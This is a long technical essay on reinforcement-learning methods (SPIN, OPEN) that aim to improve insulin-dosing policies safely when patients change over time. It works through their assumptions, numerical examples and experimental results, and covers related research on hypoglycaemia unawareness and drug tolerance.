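The slowest changes take years. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 children and adolescents followed from diagnosis, when the body often still makes some insulin. Their average daily dose was 27.2 units in the first three months, 54.0 units a year later and 65.7 units towards the end of the fourth year. The study did not adjust for weight, so part of the rise must reflect growth. But average glucose also rose, from about 126 to 164 mg/dL, so the dose probably increased by less than the need did.

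Day-to-day variation in these children's insulin doses stayed between 22% and 24%. In the first months this was roughly 6 units, while the average dose drifted upward by only 0.07 units a day, about an eightieth as much. After a year, the accumulated drift was more than four times the day-to-day variation.

### A limit on the speed of change

Chandak and colleagues designed their algorithm SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings) for gradual change. It is a Seldonian algorithm, but its constraint refers to a future day. With m recorded days, it requires

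Pr(Jₘ₊ₙ(a(D)) ≥ Jₘ₊ₙ(β)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) and β are, as before, the returned plan and the doctor's plan, and n is the number of days ahead.

If the patient may change in any way after day m, an algorithm can satisfy this guarantee only by hardly ever changing the plan. In one possible future, every plan except the doctor's does harm. To satisfy the guarantee there, the algorithm has to keep the doctor's plan for at least 95% of the records it might receive. The records end on day m and are the same whatever happens afterwards, so the algorithm must keep the doctor's plan just as often in futures where a new plan would have helped.

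An obvious remedy is to assume that the patient changes slowly. Suppose that from one day to the next, for every state and dose, the absolute changes in the transition probabilities add up to at most εₚ, and the expected reward changes by at most εᵣ. Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any fixed policy then changes by at most L per day, where

L = γRₘₐₓεₚ / (1 − γ)² + εᵣ / (1 − γ)

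and Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible size of a single reward. The second term is the change in one reward, added up over the discounted length of the episode, which is 1/(1 − γ). The first term contains this length twice. A change in the transitions alters which states the patient visits, the alteration builds up from step to step, and each altered visit changes a reward.

The squared term makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, Rₘₐₓ = 1, εₚ = 0.001 and εᵣ = 0, L is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 per episode. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the bound allows a policy's return to have fallen from the maximum to the minimum. With γ = 0.9, L is 0.09 per episode and returns lie between −10 and 10, so the same fall would take about 222 episodes.

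*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* gives an example in which performance changes by exactly L, to show that the bound cannot be smaller. But the example sets γ to 0, which removes the first term, the one that causes the trouble. A different example shows that this term is realistic too. A patient starts in a good state that scores 1 at each step, and a complication can lead to a permanent bad state that scores −1 at each step. If the complication never occurs, the return with γ = 0.99 is 100. If its probability rises to 0.0005 per step (εₚ = 0.001), the return falls to 90.6. This drop of 9.4 is close to the permitted 9.9. Tiny changes in physiology can therefore greatly affect performance where harm is irreversible.

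### Forecasting performance

Chandak and colleagues therefore place their assumption on performance itself. For every policy π, they assume that the performance on day i is

φ(i)w + ξᵢ.

Here φ(i) is a short list of known functions of the date, w is a list of unknown coefficients, and ξᵢ is random noise with mean zero, independent from day to day. With φ(i) = (1, i), the trend is a straight line, and w contains its level and slope. With φ(i) = 1, the trend is a horizontal line, which gives the stationary method. SPIN uses a Fourier basis, a set of sine and cosine waves that can represent many smooth curves. The coefficients and the noise may differ between policies.

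SPIN works in batches of a few days, and in each batch it takes the following steps.

1. It collects new days under the current plan and divides them between a training set and a test set.
2. For any plan under consideration, it uses importance sampling to estimate how well that plan would have done on each past day. In contrast to the stationary method, it keeps these daily estimates separate and does not average them.
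3. It fits the trend to the estimates by least squares, extends it to the coming days and computes a confidence interval for the forecast.
4. On the training set, it searches for the plan with the highest lower limit, which becomes the candidate.
5. On the test set, it computes a lower limit for the candidate and an upper limit for the doctor's plan, each with half of the permitted failure probability. It adopts the candidate only if the candidate's lower limit is the higher of the two.

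The doctor's plan also needs a forecast because its future performance is as unknown as the candidate's. In the published pseudocode, the patient goes back to the doctor's plan whenever a candidate fails the test, even if an earlier candidate passed. A new plan therefore has to qualify again for every batch, which is sensible because the patient may have changed since the last one.

In a simplified example, a candidate's performance falls linearly from 0.70 to 0.50 over 180 days, while the doctor's plan is known to score 0.55. The daily estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A method that assumes stationarity averages all 180 days and gets about 0.60, with a one-sided 95% margin of 0.026. The lower limit is about 0.57, so the method approves the candidate even though it now performs worse than the doctor's plan. A straight-line forecast for day 181 gives about 0.50, with a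 margin of 0.05. The lower limit is then 0.45, which is below the doctor's score, so a method that uses the forecast rejects the candidate.

The forecast's margin is nearly twice as wide because the fitted slope is also uncertain. Within the record, an error in the slope matters most at the end, and it matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The margin is 0.06 thirty days after the end of the record and 0.13 after 180 days. In the experiments, SPIN forecast average performance over only the next two to eight days.

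### The wild bootstrap

The margins in this example come from the t-test, which assumes that the noise is normal and has the same variance every day. Importance sampling makes both assumptions doubtful because its weights are very uneven and their size depends on that day's plan, which SPIN changes from time to time.

A bootstrap avoids assuming a particular distribution by generating artificial records from the real one and measuring how much the result varies across them. The common versions don't suit this problem. Drawing whole days at random treats the date as random, shuffling the errors among the days assumes that they are equally large on all days, and drawing blocks of consecutive days assumes stationarity.

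SPIN uses the *wild bootstrap*, which keeps each error on its own day but randomly changes its sign. Suppose the fitted trend is 0.60 on day 50 and the estimate for that day was 0.90, an error of 0.30. In each artificial record, day 50 gets either 0.90 or 0.30, with equal probability. The algorithm chooses the sign independently for each day, then fits the trend again and makes a new forecast. A record of m days yields up to 2ᵐ artificial records, of which the safety test used 500.

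The algorithm subtracts the original forecast from each artificial forecast and divides the difference by the artificial forecast's estimated standard error. It uses the distribution of these ratios in place of Student's t-distribution. If, for example, 5% of the ratios exceed 1.8, the one-sided 95% lower limit is the original forecast minus 1.8 times its estimated standard error. Each artificial record keeps large errors on the days they occurred, so the method can handle noise that varies over time.

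However, random signs make the artificial noise symmetric even if the real noise is skewed, although they preserve the typical size of the errors. Skewness is one of the reasons Chandak and colleagues give for avoiding the t-test. Changing signs also cannot produce an event that is missing from the record, so the wild bootstrap can miss rare, severe harm, just as the t-test does.

### Results for a shop and a diabetes patient

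Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulations. In the first, a recommender system suggests products to a user whose interest in each product rises and falls with the seasons. The second uses an open-source version of the diabetes simulator from the earlier Seldonian experiment, with the same bolus formula. They made the patient change over time by oscillating insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other body parameters between two of the simulator's configurations. The baseline policy was close to optimal for the first day, as a doctor's initial prescription might be.

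Both simulations ran at several speeds, where speed 0 means no change. The comparison method was an earlier Seldonian algorithm that tests a candidate's average performance over past episodes. Chandak and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings for each algorithm at each speed and averaged the results instead of reporting the best. This is a fair way to judge a safety method, since a hospital would not know the best settings in advance.

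The recommender results below include a version that forecasts but skips the safety test. Gain is the normalised improvement over the baseline policy, and a violation means using a policy worse than the baseline. The target for violations was 5%.

| Method | Gain at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Violations at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, with safety test | 0.85, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 | 0, 19.8, 15.3, 11.9 |
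| SPIN, data split 50–50 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.21, 0.18 | 0, 4.7, 6.4, 6.6 |
| Forecast, no safety test | 0.73, 0.22, 0.16, 0.19 | 9.4, 37.6, 40.2, 38.6 |

Once the user's interests change, SPIN has fewer violations and larger gains than the stationary method. The last row shows that forecasting alone provides no safety. Without the test, nearly four in ten policies were worse than the baseline, although the average gain remained positive.

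SPIN's violation rates of 6.4% and 6.6% are above the target. Each comes from 10,000 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 95% figure is better treated as approximate. Dividing the data differently had little effect on the rates. At speeds 1 to 3, they were between 3.6% and 5.4% with three quarters of the data in the training set, and between 4.6% and 7.0% with one quarter. Choosing the candidate with the best forecast instead of the best lower limit also barely changed the rates, which suggests that the safety test is the main limit on violations.

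SPIN is the worse choice when the patient's sensitivity doesn't drift. At speed 0 neither method violated the constraint, but SPIN's gain was 27% smaller because forecasts have wider margins. In the 180-day example, a plan with a constant performance of 0.58 would typically pass the stationary test against 0.55, with a lower limit of 0.555. With a straight-line forecast, the lower limit would be 0.53, so the plan would fail even though it is an improvement. The forecast would need almost four times as many days to shrink its margin to that of the average.

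Chandak and colleagues report the same safety pattern for the diabetes patient. The stationary method's violation rate exceeded 5% when the patient's body changed, while SPIN's stayed near the target. Average gains were similar because the stationary method sometimes found better plans than SPIN, but its harmful plans cancelled out that advantage.

The diabetes simulation is the harder of the two tests. Seasonal interests follow waves, which suit a Fourier basis, but the body parameters enter a system of nonlinear equations, so a dosing plan's performance may not follow any curve that SPIN can fit exactly. SPIN still stayed near 5%, which suggests that an approximate trend can be enough, at least for smooth oscillations and forecasts of a few days.

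The violation rate is less certain here. The true performance of a dosing plan in the simulator is unknown, so for each day Chandak and colleagues compared the average return of all runs that had left the doctor's plan with the average return under the doctor's plan. If the first average was lower, they counted all of those runs as violations. A harmful plan in one run could go uncounted if good plans in other runs made up for it. The comparison also used the overall return, whereas the experiment of Thomas and colleagues looked at low glucose alone. SPIN could forecast a separate score for low glucose in the same way, but this experiment did not include one.

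### Is slow change harmless?

The stationary method had its highest violation rate at the lowest nonzero speed. Chandak and colleagues conclude that it is a "popular misconception" that the stationarity assumption does little damage when change is slow. They argue that fast change makes the estimates fluctuate more, which widens the stationary method's confidence interval, so the method keeps the baseline and is safe by default. The gains in the table fit this account, falling from 0.12 to 0.07 as the violations decrease.

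Slow drift gives little warning because it barely changes the margin of uncertainty. In the 180-day example, the falling candidate's decline from 0.70 to 0.50 increases the standard deviation of the daily estimates from 0.20 to 0.21 and the margin from 0.025 to 0.026. This increase is too small to prevent the wrong decision, although the drift is large enough to change which decision is correct.

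Under steady drift, more data makes the calculated lower limit less reliable. An average over m days reflects the patient's condition about m/2 days ago, so its error grows in proportion to m, while the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With the drift in the example, about 0.0011 a day, the error exceeds the margin after about 70 days. From then on, the calculated lower limit is typically above the plan's current performance. With a tenth of that drift, this happens after about 330 days. Slower drift delays the failure but doesn't prevent it if the algorithm keeps adding to its record.

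Slow change can therefore be harmless if the record is short enough, because the risk depends on how far the difference between the two plans drifts over the whole record, relative to the candidate's true lead. The experiment is consistent with this. The violation rate was zero at speed 0 and 19.8% at speed 1, so a sufficiently slow drift would have stayed below 5%. The speeds are in arbitrary simulation units, so it is impossible to say where a patient like those of Royston and colleagues would fall. A violation also counts the same whether the new policy is slightly or much worse than the baseline, and slow drift may produce many small violations.

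An analyst could average only the most recent weeks of data. This reduces the error from drift but widens the margin, and the right number of weeks depends on the speed of the drift, which is unknown. SPIN instead estimates the drift, which requires assuming its form.

### What SPIN's guarantee depends on

The trend SPIN fits to past data must continue through the day of the forecast. Chandak and colleagues suggest goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the chosen curves suit the data. These tests can reject a trend that fits the record badly, but they cannot show that a trend that fits well through day 180 will continue on day 181.

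Several of the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, discuss this assumption. One reviewer lacked an intuition for what smooth performance means in terms of drifting transitions and rewards. Chandak and colleagues list the same point as an open question in a later summary of their work. The question matters in practice because a doctor may know how fast insulin sensitivity changes with age but doesn't directly know how the performance of every possible dosing plan changes. Another reviewer remarked that the functions φ seem to be known in advance. In a real application somebody has to choose them, and a poor choice can do harm. Waves are a natural choice for a menstrual or seasonal cycle, but in the study by Royston and colleagues, the children's insulin needs had doubled after a year and never returned to the earlier level.

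A third reviewer questioned how many real problems are smooth enough and asked whether an additional state variable would solve the problem instead. It would for some causes of variation. If the record shows a fever, the dosing rule can treat fever as a state, and the patient's response to insulin during a fever may be stable. This works for conditions that someone records and that occur often enough to learn from, but not for gradual loss of the body's own insulin, where each stage occurs once.

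Even with the right trend, the proof establishes the 95% guarantee only as the number of recorded days goes to infinity. It gives no bound on the error after 180 days. Bootstrap intervals often approach their nominal coverage faster than the t-test does, but that result also concerns long records. Relying on long records is awkward for a patient, because the longer the record, the less plausible it is that one fixed set of curves describes all of it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the assumption requires a global structure such as periodicity.

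The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for insulin. The infections in the records of Woldaregay and colleagues lasted one to two weeks, so bad days tend to come in runs. The wild bootstrap flips the sign of each day's residual separately, which breaks up such runs. If the correlation between successive days were 0.5 and halved with each additional day, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times as large as with independent days, and the margin of 0.05 in the example should have been nearly 0.09. Chandak and colleagues propose time-series models with correlated noise as future work.

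The guarantee does not cover sudden changes. A forecast made just before a COVID-19 infection cannot anticipate it, and a smooth curve adapts slowly afterwards. If a plan's performance had been constant for 170 days and then dropped by 0.2, a straight-line forecast ten days later would have fallen by only about 0.04. An average would have fallen by 0.01, so the forecast is better, but neither would protect the patient during the illness. SPIN also excludes changes that the treatment itself causes, because it assumes that past doses do not affect the trend.

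Another weakness is that SPIN reuses its test set, so its safety tests are not independent of earlier decisions. Using fresh data for every test would waste most of the record. Chandak and colleagues argue from their experiments that the error from reuse is negligible compared with the error from assuming stationarity. But this comparison favours SPIN because the stationary method fails so often, and some of the excess over 5% may well come from the reuse.

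Each test also has its own chance of approving a harmful plan, and with eight-day batches there are about 45 tests a year. If that chance were 5%, the maximum permitted, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one harmful plan in a year would be 90%. A harmful plan would stay in force for only eight days unless it passed again, which limits the damage. But a patient who hears "95% safe" would probably take that to describe the whole treatment, not a single update.

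A reviewer asked how much data the method needs before it is safe to use. The 180-day example understated this, because it treated the performance of the doctor's plan as known and used all the data for one test. If SPIN has to forecast both plans from half of the days, with noise of the same size, the candidate's forecast must exceed that of the doctor's plan by about 0.17, when the whole decline in the example was 0.20. With two years of data, the required margin would be about half as large. SPIN would often reject useful changes during the first months, when the needs of newly diagnosed children change fastest.

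Like the earlier diabetes algorithm, SPIN can learn only from doses that vary at random. Because it keeps updating the plan, it rewards candidate plans for remaining somewhat random, so a patient would have to accept small random variations in treatment indefinitely.

Keeping the doctor's plan can also be unsafe. If the patient's insulin sensitivity has risen by 50% since the prescription, that plan may cause dangerously low blood sugar, and SPIN would keep using it until an alternative passed the test.

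The same reviewers asked for experiments that separate the effects of SPIN's components. The published comparisons cover the data split, the choice of candidate and the safety test, but not the wild bootstrap, so its contribution over a simple t-test on the fitted trend is unknown.

### Later forecasting methods and simulators

SPIN's core procedure is to estimate past performance period by period and then fit a trend. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) criticise this procedure in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*. If conditions change often, each period contains little data and the estimates are noisy. A simple curve fitted across the periods may also extrapolate badly.

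Their alternative looks for past dates that resemble the future one. It splits the expected reward into two parts:

q(x, t, a) = g(x, φ(t), a) + h(x, t, a),

where x is the patient's condition, a the treatment, t the date and φ(t) a category such as the day of the week or the season. (This φ sorts dates into groups and is different from SPIN's curves.) To predict performance on a winter Sunday, the method gives weight to earlier winter Sundays and uses a regression model for the remainder h. The estimate has no bias if the model correctly predicts how the remainder differs between the past dates and the future one. In experiments with synthetic data and real recommendation data, it was considerably more accurate than the trend method.

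For insulin dosing, this could help when sensitivity varies with weekly routines or the menstrual cycle, but it leaves a smaller sample, since 180 days contain only about 51 weekend days. It would help less for a child whose insulin needs keep rising, because no earlier date has needs like the next one's, and the prediction then depends on the regression model.

The method assumes that a treatment affects the immediate reward but not the patient's next state, so it covers only single decisions. A dosing system that draws one plan each morning and scores the whole day would fit this assumption only approximately. Shimizu and colleagues judge their method by its mean squared error and provide no confidence limit with a failure probability δ. Their estimate could therefore improve the forecast in an algorithm like SPIN but could not replace its safety test.

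Progress on guarantees for changing patients also depends on simulators in which patients change. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a large set of simulated patients built from clinical data, for sepsis and acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) but not for diabetes. The sepsis set contains 770 individual patient models. Each model predicts the patient's next condition from the present condition, the treatment and the time until the next measurement, and adds normally distributed noise. The models do not use the calendar date as an input, so each simulated patient is stationary.

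*MedGym* includes patients who differ from one another. With treatment at fixed intervals, policies trained on the individual patient's own model reached an average organ-failure score of 6.41 (lower is better), compared with 7.23 for policies trained on a group of similar patients and 7.96 for those trained on the whole population. But a policy that works across different patients may not suit a patient who changes over time. The benchmark's main comparisons cover treatment timing, personalisation, learning from fixed records and safety between measurements, but not drift. The closest it comes to testing whether a patient stays constant is a check on one patient, in which Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first 70% of the record and found that it still captured the main trends in the remaining 30%.

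A researcher could add drift to these simulators by moving gradually from one patient model to another, much as Chandak and colleagues moved between two configurations of the diabetes simulator. The researcher would still have to choose the speed and shape of the drift. For diabetes, closed-loop records such as those of Ruan and colleagues and Royston and colleagues could supply measured values, and researchers could then estimate how often SPIN fails when patients change at realistic speeds.

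## When treatment itself changes later responses

SPIN extends a patient's past trend into the future and assumes that past doses did not cause that trend. Insulin treatment violates this assumption in at least one well-documented way, because the episodes of low glucose it can cause make people less able to notice later ones.

### Low glucose and its warning signs

In people without diabetes, a fall in glucose to about 68 mg/dL triggers the release of glucagon and adrenaline, which raise it again. At slightly lower levels, sweating, trembling and hunger prompt the person to eat, as *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* describes. People with type 1 diabetes gradually lose the glucagon response, so they come to depend on adrenaline and these warning symptoms.

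Repeated lows weaken these remaining defences. *Challenges in Modelling Hypoglycaemia-Associated Autonomic Failure*, a review of human and animal studies, reports that repeated lows reduce the glucose level that triggers hormone release and symptoms. McNeilly and McCrimmon (2018) point out in *Impaired hypoglycaemia awareness in type 1 diabetes* that some patients have symptoms only when glucose is very low, often after their thinking is already impaired.

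There is good evidence that episodes of low blood sugar themselves weaken the response to later ones. *Awakening from Sleep and Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* cites experiments in which recent lows reduced hormonal, symptomatic and cognitive responses to the next low in people without diabetes. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* reports that patients can also regain awareness of lows if they avoid them for two to three weeks. The same review reports impaired awareness in about a quarter of adults with type 1 diabetes, and six times as much severe hypoglycaemia among patients who have it. The sixfold difference is weaker evidence because it compares different patients, and those who have many lows for other reasons also lose their awareness.

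Suppose the records contain glucose, meals and active insulin, and the same dose in the same recorded state lowers a patient's glucose to 65 mg/dL in both March and April. In March the patient feels shaky and eats. In April, after several lows, the patient notices no symptoms and glucose continues to fall. The same dose in the same recorded state now has different outcome probabilities because of earlier doses, which makes this active change in the strict sense.

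A dosing algorithm may well cause this kind of harm even when its objective is sensible. Intensive insulin therapy reduces the risk of long-term complications but leads to more hypoglycaemia, according to the introduction to *Carvedilol prevents impairment of the counterregulatory response in recurrently hypoglycaemic diabetic rats*.

### A drug with tolerance

In their 2023 paper on off-policy evaluation, Chandak and colleagues illustrate active change with a robot that can walk or run to its task. Running yields a return of 10 and walking a return of 8, but running wears out the motors, which lowers later returns for both.

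A drug to which patients become tolerant can have the same structure. Suppose a strong dose initially gives a benefit of 10 a day, and each strong dose cuts the benefit of all later doses, strong or mild, by 2%. A mild dose gives 8 and causes no tolerance. The total benefit of n strong doses is

10 (1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98ⁿ⁻¹) = 500 (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

The strong dose leads by about 91 to 80 after 10 days but trails by about 227 to 240 after 30 days. The mild dose overtakes it on day 25, so anyone relying on a three-week trial would choose the wrong dose for patients who need long treatment.

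A method that treats the decline as external keeps choosing the strong dose, because on any single day that dose is 25% better than the mild one, however far the response has already fallen. After 30 strong doses, another strong dose gives a benefit of 5.5 and a mild one 4.4. The method attributes the loss to ageing or disease and assumes that both benefits will keep falling at the same rate whatever the patient takes. It therefore forecasts a total benefit over the next 30 days of 124 from the strong dose and 99 from the mild one. But tolerance stops growing when the patient switches, so the mild dose would actually give 131.

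Frequent retraining does not help either. *Performative reinforcement learning*, a separate line of work, models the problem by letting transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two goals. A *performatively stable* policy is the best one for the environment it creates, so retraining on new data returns the same policy. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest return once its effect on the environment is included. If constant use of the strong dose halved all benefits, the strong dose would earn 5 a day and the mild dose 4, so retraining would keep the strong dose. The strong dose is therefore stable, but constant use of the mild dose would earn 8 a day. According to the paper, earlier methods in this field all aimed for stable policies.

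In the basic version of this framework, the environment depends on the current policy and not on the history. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, allows a policy to be drawn at random for each episode and assumes the environment responds to that policy. But patients respond to accumulated doses, so a suitable method has to model how one day's treatment changes the next day's process.

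### A fixed rule of change

Chandak and colleagues' algorithm OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains) takes a record of n episodes under known policies and estimates how well a new policy π would do over the next L episodes. It replaces stationarity with *higher-order stationarity*, the assumption that patients' responses may change but the rule by which they change is fixed.

In the tolerance example, the performance of any policy falls by 2% after a strong dose and stays the same after a mild one. The benefit can vary from day to day, but the 2% drop is the same in the first year as in the fifth. If older patients developed tolerance faster, the assumption would fail.

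Formally, let Jᵢ(π) be the performance that π would have on day i, and let π′ be the policy that the patient actually follows that day. If π has performance j in process m, then the assumption is

Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) = y | Mᵢ = m; π′) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) = y | Jᵢ(π) = j; π′),

with the same probabilities on every day i. Passive change is the special case in which π′ makes no difference, and under stationarity Jᵢ₊₁(π) always equals Jᵢ(π). The process Mᵢ includes the day's starting state, so OPEN also covers insulin that is still active from the evening before.

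The equation's second, less obvious requirement is that today's performance must contain everything about the patient that matters for tomorrow's. A single number often can't do this. Two patients may have the same poor score today, one because of weak warning symptoms and the other because an infection has made insulin less effective, and their scores may then change quite differently.

Using a longer history sometimes solves the problem. If performance follows the wave sin(i), its present value alone is not enough to tell whether it is rising or falling, but two successive values determine the next one exactly, since sin(i + 1) = 2 cos(1) sin(i) − sin(i − 1). OPEN therefore allows the rule to depend on several past values.

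Past values don't help, however many there are, if damage stays invisible until it is complete. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a motor that wears down without losing performance and then breaks. A drug that slowly harms an organ with spare capacity would violate the assumption in the same way.

### Two counterfactual questions

OPEN first uses importance sampling, as in SPIN, to estimate how well π would have done on each past day if the patient had followed it that day. The estimate for day i is Ĵᵢ(π).

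The day-to-day changes in the estimates happened under the old policy β, so the estimates cannot yet be used for a forecast. If the patient mostly took strong doses, the estimates for the mild dose decline too, even though the mild dose would have caused no decline. OPEN therefore also estimates how well π would have done on day i + 1 if the patient had followed it on day i as well.

The answer comes from applying the weight for day i a second time. Let ρᵢ be the product of the ratios of π to β over all decisions of day i. Then

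E[Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π) = j, π followed on day i] = E[ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ = m, β followed].

The proof works because a policy can influence tomorrow's process only through today's events. Reweighting today's events to match π therefore also gives the right distribution of tomorrow's process.

Suppose a clinic gives the strong dose at random on 20% of days and wants to evaluate giving it every day. Strong days get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and mild days get a weight of 0. If the strong dose is worth 10 today, it will be worth 9.8 tomorrow after a strong dose and 10 after a mild one. The average under the clinic's current policy is 0.2 × 9.8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.96, an apparent loss of 0.4% a day. Applying the second weight changes the average to 0.2 × 5 × 9.8 + 0.8 × 0 × 10 = 9.8, which gives the correct loss of 2% a day.

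The difference reverses the decision. For a new patient with no tolerance, the 30-day totals are:

| | Strong dose daily | Mild dose daily |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the first weight only | 283 | 227 |
| True total | 227 | 240 |

The same error affects the Seldonian guarantee for the past average. If earlier doses caused the decline, the reweighted average for the strong dose over the clinic's first 30 days would be about 9.4, but a patient who had taken that dose throughout would have averaged 7.6.

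If the new policy is the same as the old one, all weights equal 1 and the second question makes no difference. A doctor who only wants to know whether the current plan will keep working can extend the past trend without knowing what causes it.

The second weight reduces the amount of usable data. In the example, only pairs of consecutive strong days count, which is one pair in 25. The formula also assumes that tomorrow's process depends only on today's process and events. If it depended directly on the events of the previous two weeks, the correction would need a weight for each of those days, and the largest product would be 5¹⁴, about six billion.

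### Noisy estimates and instrumental variables

OPEN now has to estimate the rule by which performance changes from day to day. In the simplest version, the expected performance tomorrow is θ times the performance today, with θ = 0.98 for daily strong doses. The obvious method, a least-squares regression of tomorrow's estimates on today's, gives the wrong value of θ even with unlimited data, because today's performance is itself only an estimate.

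Suppose a patient takes the strong dose every day, so that no weights are necessary. The true performance today is 10, but chance makes the estimate 15 half the time and 5 the other half. Tomorrow's expected performance is 9.8 in both cases. A least-squares line through the origin has the slope

average of (today × tomorrow) / average of (today²) = (15 × 9.8 + 5 × 9.8) / (15² + 5²) = 0.784.

The regression estimates a loss of 22% a day when the true loss is 2%. Random errors in tomorrow's value cancel out over many days, but the denominator squares the errors in today's value, so they add up instead. In general, the slope is multiplied by S/(S + V), where S is the average squared true performance and V is the variance of the errors.

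Chandak and colleagues expect this bias to be extreme with importance sampling, whose estimates are very noisy. Their formula treats the errors in today's estimate and in the regression's target as uncorrelated. When the new policy differs from the old one, the estimate and the target both contain ρᵢ, so their errors are usually correlated. The size of the bias may then differ from the formula's value, though least squares is still unreliable.

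An *instrumental variable* can correct the bias. This is a further measurement that correlates with the true input but not with the error in it. OPEN can use the estimate for the previous day, since yesterday's performance is related to today's, while the random error in today's estimate is uncorrelated with yesterday's estimate. The slope becomes

θ̂ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ Ĵᵢ.

The ratio no longer involves multiplying any estimate by itself. In the example, yesterday's true performance was 10.2, so the ratio approaches (10.2 × 9.8)/(10.2 × 10) = 0.98. Equivalently, OPEN can first predict today's performance from yesterday's estimate, which removes much of the noise, and then regress tomorrow's performance on that prediction.

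The correction works badly when successive estimates are only weakly correlated, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in it greatly change the result. Chandak and colleagues found the plain importance-sampling estimate too weak as an instrument, so they used the observed return and a normalised version of the estimate instead. To reduce the variance further, they applied the weights to the regression's squared errors rather than to the outcomes.

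### Experiments without a changing patient

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations:

- The walking and running robot.
- A car that has to climb a hill and loses engine power in proportion to how fast it drove before.
- The diabetes simulator, with body parameters that oscillate as in the SPIN experiment.
- Four air ambulances that serve 34 zones in a region of conflict. The rate of urgent calls oscillates, and each ambulance becomes slower the more often the controller uses it.

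In each simulation, OPEN received 2,000 past episodes and predicted the performance of a different policy over the next 200. For a patient with one episode a day, it would need five and a half years of records to forecast less than seven months. To find the new policy's true performance, Chandak and colleagues copied the simulated environment at the end of the record and averaged 30 possible futures under that policy. They ran 30 trials per method at each speed of change.

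The first comparison method, weighted importance sampling, averages all past episodes and assumes stationarity. The second is a version of it that uses only the latest 400 episodes. The third, Pro-WLS, fits waves to past performance and is designed for passive change.

The paper plots the errors as curves, so the results mainly show how the methods rank. The stationary method had more bias when change was faster. Pro-WLS had less bias, and OPEN generally had the least. In one illustrative run, the robot mostly walked under the old policy and mostly ran under the new one. OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster under the new policy than it had in the past.

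OPEN was not always the most accurate. In a longer account of the experiments, Chandak reports that OPEN had the largest bias of the methods when the robot's environment was stationary. At the highest speed in the ambulance simulation, it had the lowest bias but a relatively high mean squared error, because its predictions varied a lot between trials. This variation matters as much as the bias, because a hospital would have only one record and so only one prediction.

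OPEN also beat Pro-WLS for the diabetes patient. This patient's body parameters oscillated independently of the doses, so there was no active change and the second counterfactual question was unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute OPEN's advantage to its form of forecast, because a rule that predicts each value from earlier ones extrapolates better than a sum of waves. This explanation is relevant to SPIN, which also uses waves. OPEN's main innovation remains untested on a simulated patient whose responses depend on past treatment.

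The experiments also used old policies that made evaluation easier. Except in the robot simulation, each old policy was an equal mixture of the new policy and random actions, which keeps every ratio of π to β at 2 or less. Doctors do not choose doses this way, so the ratios in hospital records can be much larger.

### Making the changing quantity part of the state

Any process becomes stationary if its state includes whatever is changing. Chandak and colleagues accept this, which raises the question of why OPEN is necessary.

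For the tolerance example, the enlarged state only needs to include the number k of strong doses given so far. A strong dose in state k always gives a benefit of 10 × 0.98ᵏ, whatever the date. A standard planning method would account for the benefit later lost to tolerance. For a treatment of exactly 30 days, it would choose 18 mild doses followed by 12 strong ones, for a total benefit of 252, which is better than either fixed dose. Tolerance matters little near the end because few doses remain.

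Weakened warning symptoms suit this approach reasonably well, as a fever does. The number of lows a glucose sensor records over the past three weeks is an imperfect but useful measure of awareness. Because awareness recovers, the same patient can pass through similar states many times, and other patients provide more examples. For this mechanism, a larger state is probably better than OPEN, because methods with a guarantee could still use the larger state.

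Tolerance makes the statistics harder because it links the days of treatment, turning 30 separate episodes into one episode with 30 decisions. If the clinic gives strong doses at random on 20% of days, only about one patient in 800 receives the mild dose on all 30. Importance sampling would have almost no data for the all-mild plan, and the analyst would have to rely on a model of how tolerance develops.

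Public health, by contrast, has a single history that does not repeat. Its state would have to include hospital facilities, the age of the population and the effects of all earlier treatments. The transition probabilities would be fixed in principle, but nobody could estimate them because each state would occur only once.

Methods for a single endless episode exist, but they rely on stable long-run frequencies, which ageing rules out. Chandak and colleagues note that the off-policy versions also require the analyst to observe the full state. For an ageing patient, records of other patients can partly make up for the missing repetition, but a population has no such substitute.

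An analyst who assumes higher-order stationarity can work without repetition by treating each *change* as a sample. Thirty years of data contain 29 year-to-year changes, and if they all follow one rule, the analyst can estimate that rule from them. This is a strong assumption in public health, since a new class of drugs or a pandemic could alter the rule itself. The sample is also small compared with the 2,000 episodes in the experiments.

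Defining each patient as an episode would provide more data but make the effect nearly impossible to detect. If 10,000 treatments together reduced a drug's later benefit by 2%, one treatment would reduce it by about 0.0002%. OPEN would have to detect a change that small in the noisy, weighted outcomes of successive patients.

### Consistency without a limit on harm

Chandak and colleagues prove that OPEN's estimate of θ is *strongly consistent*, meaning that with probability 1 it approaches the true value as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The proof assumes higher-order stationarity, a limit on the importance weights, a correlation between successive performance estimates, and linearity in both stages of the regression. It covers only rules that use one past value, so it does not apply directly to the experiments, which used several hundred.

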